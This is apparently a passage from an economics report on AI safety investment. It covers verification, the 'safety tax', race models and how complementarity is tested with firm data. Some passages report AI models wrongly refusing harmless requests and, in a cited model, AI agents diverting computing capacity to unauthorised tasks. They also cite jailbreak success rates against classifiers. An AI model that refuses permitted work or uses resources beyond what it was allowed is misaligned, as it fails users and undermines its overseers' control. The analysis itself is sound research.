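In the model by Catalini and colleagues, human oversight and verified machine output are complements because the formula for useful labour multiplies them, each raised to a power. If both powers are one half, useful labour is the square root of oversight times verified output. When verified output rises from 1 to 4 and oversight stays at 1, useful labour only doubles, and an extra unit of oversight adds twice as much useful labour as before. Catalini and colleagues chose this formula partly because it is easy to work with. Since the formula assumes complementarity, the model can't be evidence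 for it.

They also expect experienced verifiers to become rarer, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the work that juniors used to do. In the simple version of their model, halving the amount of hands-on practice eventually halves the stock of experience, which doubles the cost of verification if wages don't change. They cite research showing a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their prediction, but the research didn't measure workers' ability to spot mistakes.

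### Whether firms would pay for the checking

Catalini and colleagues accept that a firm may sensibly release unverified AI if its own expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking. They expect firms to hire experts where the law makes them pay for failures, as in much of healthcare and finance, but not where harm is spread thinly over many people.

According to a footnote in their paper, each firm adds verification effort until the cost of a little more equals the product of four quantities: the share of the harm that the firm bears, how far its agents depart from what people intended, the amount of work the agents do, and how much a little more effort improves verification across the economy. If the last of these is constant and the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, doubling the agents' work doubles the firm's effort, as expected of complements. But a firm that bears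 a fifth of the harm makes only a fifth of the effort it would make if it bore all the harm.

The same condition can also lead a firm to verify less. If its agents do twice as much work but depart from their instructions half as often, the firm's verification effort doesn't change. If departures fall by more than half, that effort falls too. Better AI therefore raises the return to verification only if the amount of work grows faster than reliability, and Catalini and colleagues don't measure either.

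Even a firm that wants to verify more of its AI's output may not find enough people to do it, so it would probably check samples rather than everything. The total amount of checking could then rise while the share of output that anyone has checked falls.

Firms can have AI check AI, which gets cheaper along with AI's other work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its cases wrong and a human reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors, so that 1% of cases go out wrong. An AI reviewer that made many of the same mistakes might catch only half, and 5% would go out wrong, even though the firm could truthfully report that it had reviewed every case. The size of the problem depends on how much the two systems' errors overlap. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap is large but do not estimate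 it. It might be much smaller if the checker were built on a different model or tested the result by another method.

When all firms increase their checking, it may also achieve less than each of them expects. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* includes a version of its model in which owners can pay for verification that makes AI agents less inclined to divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, and firms compete for the staff who work alongside them. Wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so the agents, which are partly rewarded for profit, have less incentive to do it. This offsets some of the benefit, so adding verification without changing AI capacity doesn't necessarily leave people better off, but a small shift in all firms' spending from AI capacity to verification can. For society,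 the next dollar may therefore be better spent on checking the AI that firms already have than on buying more AI capacity and verification together, even if each firm sees them as complements.

Checking is also scarce partly because of how Catalini and colleagues define it. Wu's (2026) *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a California state senator's town hall, summarizes their rule as "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized". They apply this rule to verification too, so once a machine can run a check, such as an automatic test of code, they count it as execution. Oversight then includes only the checks nobody has yet automated, and these will look scarce however much checking machines do. A firm's monitoring budget covers both automated and human checks. Their paper also notes that people can confirm mathematical proofs and protein structures without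 understanding how the AI found them, so in some fields checking could get cheaper almost as fast as the work being checked.

The model also takes wages and verification budgets as given, although the argument depends on how both respond to AI, and it only sketches what happens in competitive markets. Catalini and colleagues recommend cryptographic records of what AI systems did as a way to cut the cost of verification. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, Catalini founded the MIT Cryptoeconomics Lab and co-created the digital currency Diem, which readers may want to bear in mind. Such records could show which model acted and what data it used, but not whether a loan was a good one, which is the kind of checking Catalini and colleagues expect to be most expensive.

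## When safety work lowers performance

In Choi's model, security spending costs money but never makes the AI worse. Real safeguards often do. A filter uses computing power, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) credit the researcher Paul Christiano with the term "safety tax" for what developers lose by adding such safeguards. These losses take several forms, some much easier to measure than others.

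### What developers give up

Of the ways safety work can lower performance, the extra computing power it uses is the easiest to measure. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing by 23.7%. A more accurate classifier, which read questions and answers together, needed 50% more computing power. Anthropic then added a check that reads the model's internal activity, uses very little computing power, and passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger classifier. This reduced the extra computing to about 1%. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction in computing compared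 with using the more accurate classifier alone.

OpenAI uses a model that reasons through a written safety policy to judge other models' outputs. This took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking and adjusts them later, so 16% is probably close to the peak.

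These checks can also slow responses, though OpenAI gives no figure for the delay. It sometimes runs the check while the model is responding and steps in if it finds something unsafe. The user then doesn't have to wait, but may see part of an unsafe answer first.

Anthropic's first classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and the newer system refuses 0.05%. These are averages over all traffic, and people who work on biology or computer security can be refused much more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, two months after the launch, the company cut the number of biology requests handed to a weaker model by about 85%. Wrong refusals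 can also lose a developer customers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

These safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to measure how much performance is lost. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

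The loss from delay is the least certain. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model publicly because of its hacking ability. Fable 5, which has similar abilities but stronger safeguards, came out about two months later, on June 9. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how soon it would have released such a model without the safeguards. In the month before launch, the company also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, whose work presumably slowed. This is the shared-budget problem from the theory section, with skilled staff as the scarce resource.

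### Abilities lost by accident and on purpose

Safety training can unintentionally weaken a model's other abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training models to reason step by step before answering made them less safe. Further training on a set of safety examples called DirectRefusal made them safer again, but reduced reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points in one model and 14.64 in another. A different set of examples, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety.

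Later research suggests that much of this loss is avoidable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to safety examples that people or other models wrote, which don't match the way the model reasons. Rewriting the examples in the DirectRefusal dataset to fit the model raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with standard training on that dataset, and kept the safety gains.

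Researchers disagree about whether the tax can reach zero, and some definitions assume an answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, and notes that a slight loss remained even with improved methods. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the loss, defines the tax as any fall in reasoning performance after safety training. The second definition seems better because it leaves the size of the tax to be measured.

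Moonshot, a Chinese developer, deliberately weakened the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026 that anyone can download and run. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company took cyberattack material out of the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, solved only 33.3%. The cuts therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the new model is still far better at hacking than K3.

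Moonshot said it didn't want to extend what open models can do in cyberattacks. The cuts were large enough to matter by that standard, since DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, above the released version of K3.1 Pro but below the uncut one. The cuts also seem to have done little harm to ordinary coding. Constantin gives the released model 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, though the uncut version might have scored higher than the released one. Some customers probably lost useful capabilities, because the skills that help an attacker also help a company find flaws in its own software. Moonshot had fewer alternatives than Anthropic, since a developer can't monitor or update a model that people run on their own machines.

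### Safeguards that weaken other safeguards

Safety practices can also get in each other's way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes three studies of such trade-offs.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of facial images and tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. No method improved all four qualities. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can identify individual records, improved privacy on all four sets, but it reduced fairness and explainability and lowered accuracy by as much as 33 percentage points.

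Wasif and colleagues (2025) studied institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data. In a test on Alzheimer's scans, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Two methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. A firm may therefore be able to choose whether to give up accuracy or use more computing power. A firm with plenty of computing power and strict accuracy requirements would presumably choose encryption.

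Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models. GPT-4 scored highest on robustness and accuracy, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output, scoring 0.98 out of 1. Mistral 7B was robust but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic output. These results are weaker evidence of a trade-off because the models came from different developers, who may have had different priorities. To measure a safety tax, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the safeguard, as Kemmerzell and Schreiner did.

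All three studies concern narrow tasks or older models, and Stanford HAI notes that researchers have no shared way to compare trade-offs. The figures suggest that a safety tax can be large, but they are not a reliable estimate of its size in current products.

### When better performance makes safety harder

A safety tax might stay the same as AI improves, or it might grow. Jensen and colleagues model developers who compete to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance (p) and safety (s). If it uses an amount P for performance and S for safety, then

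p = B × P^b and s = A × S^a ÷ p^t.

Here, a and b are the returns to the safety and performance inputs, while A and B reflect how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The safety-tax parameter, t, determines how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. (In the paper, a, b and t are α, β and θ.) Safety, s, is the odds of not causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

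Doubling the safety input multiplies s by 2^a. Doubling the performance input multiplies p by 2^b, which divides s by 2^(bt). Doubling both therefore multiplies safety by

2^(a − bt).

The table shows the results when a and b are both 0.5. The last column gives the increase in safety input needed to keep safety constant if the performance input doubled.

| t | Effect on safety of doubling both inputs | Safety input needed to keep safety constant |
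|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | × 1.68 | × 0.71 |
| 0 | × 1.41 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | × 1.41 |
| 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | × 2.83 |

A developer with t = 1.5 that always spends half its computing power on safety will become less safe as it grows, while one with t = 0.5 will become safer.

Developers in the model choose their own split. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, the winner gets nothing for winning and every developer suffers a loss. Jensen and colleagues conclude that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if t is greater than a/b and less likely if t is smaller. They couldn't solve the model with algebra, so they checked this by computing the outcome for many combinations of values.

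Suppose there are two developers, each with a 90% chance of not causing a disaster, and a disaster costs each of them half of what winning is worth. With a and b at 0.5, the model gives these results when the price of computing power halves:

| | t = 0.5 | t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for performance | × 2.10 | × 1.79 |
| Computing power for safety | × 1.84 | × 2.09 |
| Money spent on safety | −8% | +5% |
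| Each developer's chance of not causing a disaster | 91.0% | 89.4% |

When t is 1.5, both developers spend more money on safety and devote a larger share of their computing power to it, but still become less safe. When t is 0.5, they spend less on safety and become safer. In both cases, anyone using their safety budgets to judge whether risk had risen or fallen would get it wrong.

Making computing power cheaper for only one developer can also reduce safety at first. But if the discount is large enough, a safe outcome becomes almost certain, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to concentrate on safety. This depends on a fixed prize for winning. A developer that also profited from extra performance would have a reason to keep improving it. Jensen and colleagues also find that moderate discounts can reduce safety even when they go to a developer somewhat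 more worried about safety than its rivals.

The model doesn't determine the value of t, and its formula for safety rests on much less evidence than its formula for performance. Anthropic's classifiers now need less computing power, but that doesn't establish t either. It means the company gets more safety from the same computing power, which is a rise in A, while the effect of cheaper computing depends on t, a and b. To estimate t, researchers would have to measure how much it costs to make a weaker and a stronger AI model equally safe.

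### Why a trade-off need not make them substitutes

A safeguard that lowers performance can still be worth more to a firm with better AI. Suppose a developer has a model worth 100 and an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out this value. A safeguard raises the chance to 90% but lowers the model's value by 5%. Expected profit rises from 80 to 85.5, a gain of 5.5. With a model worth 200, the same safeguard raises expected profit from 160 to 171, a gain of 11. The interaction effect is the difference between the two gains, +5.5, so capability and the safeguard are complements despite the safety tax.

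This happens because profit is the chance of avoiding disaster times the value of performance, so a developer with a better AI model has more to lose from a disaster. The payoff in the model by Jensen and colleagues is also a product, the chance of a safe outcome times the chance of winning. However, when t is positive, higher performance also makes each level of safety more expensive, which works against this effect.

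Whether the safeguard and the stronger model are complements or substitutes depends on how fast the tax grows with capability. If the tax is still 5% on the weaker model but 12% on the stronger one, adding the safeguard to the stronger model lowers expected profit from 160 to 158.4, so the developer drops the safeguard when it upgrades. The interaction effect is now −7.1. The two become substitutes once the tax on the stronger model passes about 8%.

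Safety practices and capability can also be substitutes if the developer doesn't suffer from the disaster. If all the harm falls on outsiders and sales continue as before, the safeguard costs the developer 5 with the weaker model and 10 with the stronger one. Even a constant 5% tax therefore makes the safeguard less attractive as capability grows. A liability rule that made the developer pay for the harm could make the two complements without any change in the technology.

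Fable 5 suggests another way that a safeguard that lowers performance can make capability more valuable. Anthropic writes that it accepted more wrong refusals so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available. If it would otherwise have withheld the model from the public, a product with irritating refusals should be compared with no general product at all. The safeguards were probably worth much more to Anthropic for this model than for a weaker one that it could have released without them.

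### Safety work that improves the product

Jensen and colleagues set the tax, t, low or negative for products such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. At t = −0.5, better performance makes safety easier, and doubling both inputs raises safety by more than two thirds.

There is some experimental evidence that safety work does not always lower performance. When Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained their image classifiers on more varied pictures to make them more robust, accuracy and explainability also improved, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to think through its safety policies, and reports that they are more capable than earlier models without reasoning and safer in several respects. This is weaker evidence, because the models might have been even more capable without the safety training.

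Even a firm that cares only about sales has a reason to do this kind of safety work, but the work isn't necessarily a complement to capability. Suppose robustness training raises the value of a weaker model from 100 to 110, and the value of a stronger model, which already makes fewer mistakes, from 200 to 204. The training adds 6 less to the stronger model, so the interaction effect is −6. The firm would train both models if training cost less than 4 per model, but only the weaker one if it cost 5.

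Whether safety work lowers performance can also depend on how people use the product. Jensen and colleagues distinguish investing in a better system from deciding where to let it operate. Better sensors and software might make a self-driving car both more capable and safer. Letting the same car drive on city streets as well as highways makes it more useful, but keeping it equally safe then takes more work. Raising the payment limit on the bank's refund agent would have a similar effect.

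## How competition and suppliers shape what a firm spends

The bank in the earlier examples rents the model behind its refund agent, so some of the agent's safety comes from the model's developer, and the bank pays for it through its fees. The bank also competes with other banks, which may rent the same model. In some economic models that include suppliers and rivals, competition leads firms to invest more in safety than they would if they could coordinate, and in others it leads them to cut safety to get ahead.

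### How a supplier and its customers share the work

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add, and the agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

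Each agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(effective safety data)^β.

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra accident cost when training is imperfect, and β is how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. The formula follows research on how AI models' errors fall as their training data grows. Effective safety data is

k + (n + 1)^ρ,

where k is the agency's own data and n is the provider's. The 1 represents how safe the model is before any extra training. The exponent ρ, which is between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's data carries over to the agency's work. The agency's own data counts in full because it comes from the agency's own customers.

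Suppose β is 1, ρ is 0.5, b is 0.01 and a unit of the agency's data costs 1. Ignoring competition for now, an agency with 10,000 sales loses 100 ÷ (effective safety data) to accidents that more training could prevent. It adds data until another unit would save less than it costs. The table shows the result for different levels of sales and provider data.

| Sales | Provider's data | Effective data from provider | Agency's own data | Total effective data |
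|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 15 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 63 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 143 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

AI use and safety work are complements in this model because a safer chatbot prevents more accidents when it handles more sales. With 15 units of provider data, adding 6 units of its own data saves the agency 15 at 10,000 sales and 60 at 40,000, an interaction effect of +45. A safer chatbot also makes each sale cheaper, so the agency wants to sell more. But safety grows more slowly than use, since total effective data only doubles when sales quadruple.

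The provider's safety work and the agency's are substitutes because the formula adds them together. The agency's 6 units save it 15 when the provider contributes 4 units of effective data, but only 5.4 when the provider contributes 8. In the third row of the table, the agency has two thirds less safety data of its own than in the first row and is exactly as safe.

Better AI can increase or reduce the agency's safety work, as it can with verification in Catalini and colleagues' model. It makes bookings cheaper, which increases sales, but it also makes fewer mistakes, which lowers b.

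### Competition among deployers

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. This gives it a good reason to invest in safety, but much of its gain is its rivals' loss. Tsoy finds that competing agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical). The market size is set so that ten agencies each choose 10 units of effective data.

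| | Two agencies | Ten agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Effective data that each agency chooses | 15 | 10 |
| Level that maximises industry profit | 13 | 5 |

With ten agencies, each chooses twice as much safety as would be best for the industry as a whole. Yet each is less safe than either agency in the two-agency market, because it has fewer sales and so gains less from preventing accidents. The same model can therefore support the claim that competition raises safety or that it lowers it, depending on the comparison.

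Investing more than the industry wants isn't necessarily investing too much for society. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes customers' gains from their purchases but not the harm accidents do to them. When an extension adds this harm, the best level of safety can be higher or lower, because safer chatbots have fewer accidents per sale but also sell more.

### Why the provider may invest too little

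In the main model, the provider bears no losses from accidents. It invests in safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model, and it gets only a share of their gain through bargaining.

Suppose the provider gets half of that gain through flat subscription fees, its data also costs 1 per unit, and it supplies ten agencies that each want 10 units of effective data. The provider collects about 5 units of data, which give each agency 2.5 units of effective data. The industry would do best if it collected 24, which would give each agency 5. The agencies supply the rest of their 10 units themselves, so customers are equally safe in both cases, but the industry pays about 80 instead of 74 because ten agencies are duplicating work that the provider could have done once.

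The provider's low investment can also make the chatbots less safe. If fifty agencies in different cities hardly compete and each has 10,000 sales, the provider now has enough customers to supply each agency with 10.8 units of effective data, and the agencies add nothing. The best level for the industry is 13.6. The agencies don't make up the difference here because another unit is worth less than 1 to each of them, even though one unit from the provider would help all fifty.

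These results depend on some strong assumptions. The firms are identical, and AI doesn't help any of them drive a rival out of business. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Extra safety data also never makes the chatbot less useful. Tsoy's reasoning is that a firm has already chosen its preferred balance of safety and usefulness, and more data just gets the model closer to it. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, but much less so for the filters in the last section, which blocked harmless questions. (The assumptions also matter for policy. A minimum safety standard never lowers safety investment in this model, but a weak one can in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari.)

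### Races to be first

Race models assume a different kind of market, in which whoever finishes first gets most of the gain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Safety, s, runs from 0 to 1, and the winner's s is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, so e measures the enmity between teams. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, so a higher μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners.

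Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose full safety if this is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

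Even in this race, capability and safety can rise together. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level proportional to that capability. With two teams and e set to 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and one with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. A survey would find that the more capable team was safer, although the race had led both teams to cut safety.

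In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, if the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends only on the size of its lead. A leader with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5 when its rival's capability is 0.3, but only 0.1 when its rival's is 0.7. The winner is therefore safer when the leader gains capability and less safe when the rival does. With two teams, the chance of disaster is 67% whether they know each other's capabilities or only their own, compared with 50% when they know neither. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information can make a race more dangerous.

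### What later models change

The teams in that model choose their safety once and can't react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Whatever its rival does, a firm wants to continue as long as another month of development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that month's chance of disaster. If the gain is 3% and the risk is 2%, it continues. Once the risk is higher than the gain, it would rather stop if its rival stops too.

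If each firm can see immediately when the other stops racing, both will stop, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. Both may race on until there is a disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Information about whether a rival has stopped therefore usually helps, but information about how strong it is can make a race worse. Some developers have frontier safety frameworks that allow weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without such safeguards.

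*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it for one period first. The model focuses on how much of its advantage the first mover keeps. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 1 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one loses 4.5. An untested release loses 0.1 on average in the first period (0.8 − 0.9). Testing finds every fault, so the firms would earn the most in total if both waited.

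The table shows what they do instead if the two systems' risks have a correlation of 0.5 and the firms value both periods equally.

| Market share the first mover keeps after its rival enters | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| 55% | Both test first |
| 60% | Both test or both release now, depending on what each expects |
| 70% | Both release now |

If both firms release now, each expects to earn 0.39, compared with 0.44 if both test first. At 60%, fear of missing out is enough to start a race that neither firm would have started alone.

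In this example, firms are more likely to race when their technology is similar. If one firm's system is safe, the other's probably is too, so they will probably have to share the market later, which makes a head start more valuable. But when testing is poor, similarity can instead lead a firm to hold back and learn from its rival's release whether the technology is safe, even when the two would earn more in total by both releasing now.

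In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, like the fixed budget in the theory section. More competitors shift the industry's resources towards speed. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but makes it safer only when there are few enough firms. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

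*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people behave this way. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind that built up a risk to themselves. Their choices seemed to depend on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as on their attitude to risk. But every pair faced the same kind of competition, so the experiment doesn't show how much more safely people would have acted without a rival. It also didn't include bystanders who could be harmed, or a company with a reputation to protect.

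### Which kind of market a firm is in

Tsoy's prediction is more plausible when the firm pays for its own accidents. A travel agency whose chatbot gives bad advice may lose the customer or have to pay a refund, and these costs grow with its sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, how firms sell AI may also affect how much safety users demand.

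A race is more likely when a short lead brings a large and lasting advantage. Choi and colleagues describe several ways this could happen for developers. User data might improve the next model, AI might speed up the developer's own research, and customers might find it hard to switch. A bank that launches a refund agent a month before its rivals probably gains much less, since they can soon rent a similar model. Most deployers therefore seem closer to Tsoy's travel agencies than to Armstrong and colleagues' teams.

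The prize for commercial leadership may drive labs to race more than the fact that others share the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that develop very advanced AI in 18 months when they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership would close over 90% of that gap in risk, even if each lab still ignored the danger to the others. When Gan removes the contest and this disregard for others in both orders and averages the results, the contest explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. These figures are illustrative because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed racing speed.

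It also matters whether safety work delays a release. In Tsoy's model, agencies pay for safety data but all start selling at the same time, so extra safety work doesn't make an agency late to market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Extra safety spending may not remove the danger if the race continues. In Gan's model, making every lab raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%.

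The same company can face both kinds of incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage AI developers to prevent many types of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. It cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer might therefore spend more each year on making its chatbot's answers reliable, which customers notice, while giving its staff less time to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Its total safety budget would rise, so the total alone would not reveal the cut in testing time.

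## How complementarity is tested with firm data

In theory, safety and capability can be either complements or substitutes, so researchers need data on what firms do and earn to find out which they are. Economists have two standard tests, developed for practices such as bonuses, delegation and computer use. In the adoption test, researchers check whether firms with one practice are more likely to have the other, after adjusting for other differences between firms. In the performance test, they check whether firms with both practices earn more than the separate effects of the two would predict.

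### What each test assumes

*Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) shows that both tests can be derived from the same profit function. In the theory section's worked example, profit includes the term kcs, where c is capability and s is safety. A researcher with profit data can estimate k directly, as the extra profit that goes with having more of both, while one without it can use the firm's best choice, c = R + ks, and look for k in the relationship between capability and safety.

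The adoption test assumes that enough firms choose the practices that earn them the most. If firms picked their practices at random, AI and monitoring would be unrelated in the data even if they were strong complements. The performance test compares firms with different practices, so it needs enough firms to make less profitable choices. Suppose every firm were like the earlier one, which earns 12 with AI and monitoring and 10 with AI alone. If they all made the most profitable choice, they would all have both, and a researcher would observe only the 12, with no firms earning 10 to compare it with.

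Researchers often prefer the performance test for new practices because firms are still experimenting with them, as is largely the case with AI agents. But the test requires figures on profit or productivity, so an ordinary survey of AI use and AI policies can support only the adoption test.

### How good management can look like complementarity

Suppose half of all firms are well managed. Each of these firms adopts AI with probability 0.8 and, independently, adopts monitoring with probability 0.8. In the other half, both probabilities are 0.2. Out of 1,000 firms, we would expect the following numbers.

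| | Monitoring | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 340 | 160 |
| No AI | 160 | 340 |

Of the 500 AI users, 68% monitor, compared with 32% of the non-users. AI has no effect on whether any of these firms monitor. The gap appears because 80% of the AI users are well managed, and well-managed firms tend both to use AI and to monitor. It would disappear if a researcher could compare AI users with non-users among firms of the same management quality. Researchers can easily adjust for firm size in this way, but management quality is much harder to measure.

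The same firms can bias the performance test. Suppose that AI earns 10 in a well-managed firm and nothing in the others, while monitoring costs every firm 1 and brings in nothing. The true interaction effect is then zero in every firm. Suppose also that 94% of the firms with both practices are well managed, compared with half of those with AI alone. Firms with both therefore earn 8.4 on average, firms with AI alone earn 5, firms with monitoring alone earn −1, and firms with neither earn 0. The estimated interaction effect is 8.4 − 5 + 1 + 0, or 4.4.

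Adding management quality to the regression as an ordinary control variable leaves this estimate at 4.4, because that control allows well-managed firms to earn more overall, but here they earn more from AI specifically. The researcher has to let the effect of AI differ between well-managed and other firms. Masschelein and Moers find that most accounting studies using the performance test omit this kind of adjustment.

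### When the returns are hidden

Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, treat this as a general problem. Each practice has higher returns in some firms than in others, for reasons that managers may know but researchers can't observe. The direction of the resulting error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how these unobserved differences in returns are correlated across practices. For example, if the firms that gain most from AI also tend to gain most from monitoring, the adoption test can make unrelated practices look like complements.

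The performance test can also go wrong when the hidden returns to AI and monitoring are unrelated to each other. Suppose AI and monitoring are each worth −4, −1 or 4 to a firm on their own, and all nine combinations are equally common. Having both always adds 3, so the two are complements in every firm. Each firm knows its own values and makes its most profitable choice.

| Choice | Types of firm, out of nine | Average profit |
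|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 6 |
| AI alone | 1 | 4 |
| Monitoring alone | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 |

The performance test gives 6 − 4 − 4 + 0, or −2, which wrongly implies that AI and monitoring are substitutes. The only firms that use AI alone are those for which AI is very valuable and monitoring is very costly, so they earn much more from AI alone than most firms would.

The adoption test correctly identifies AI use and monitoring as complements here. Four of the five types that use AI also monitor, compared with one of the four types that don't use AI. If the two did not interact, a third of each group would monitor.

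Simulations by Masschelein and Moers also favour the adoption test. In samples of 300 simulated firms, each firm tried between 2 and 64 random combinations of two practices and kept the most profitable. The adoption test detected complementarity even when firms had tried few combinations, and it didn't give too many false positives. The performance test gave too many false positives however many combinations firms tried, and it missed more true cases as they tried more. When a hidden factor affected both practices, both tests became less accurate, but the adoption test was still the better of the two.

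This contradicts Carree, Lokshin and Belderbos (2010), who argue in *A note on testing for complementarity and substitutability* that the adoption test can never be definitive, because a hidden common cause may explain the correlation. They argue that the performance test doesn't have this weakness, but the example in which AI pays off only in well-managed firms shows that it does. Still, Masschelein and Moers don't show that the adoption test is reliable for AI and safety practices, because their simulated firms can have as much of both practices as they like, whereas many real firms have to pay for both from one budget.

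### How a shared budget hides complementarity

The next table compares three versions of the firm from the theory section that differ only in R, the return to capability. All three have k = 0.5, so capability and safety are complements.

| | Free to spend more: capability, safety | Budget of 4: capability, safety |
|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
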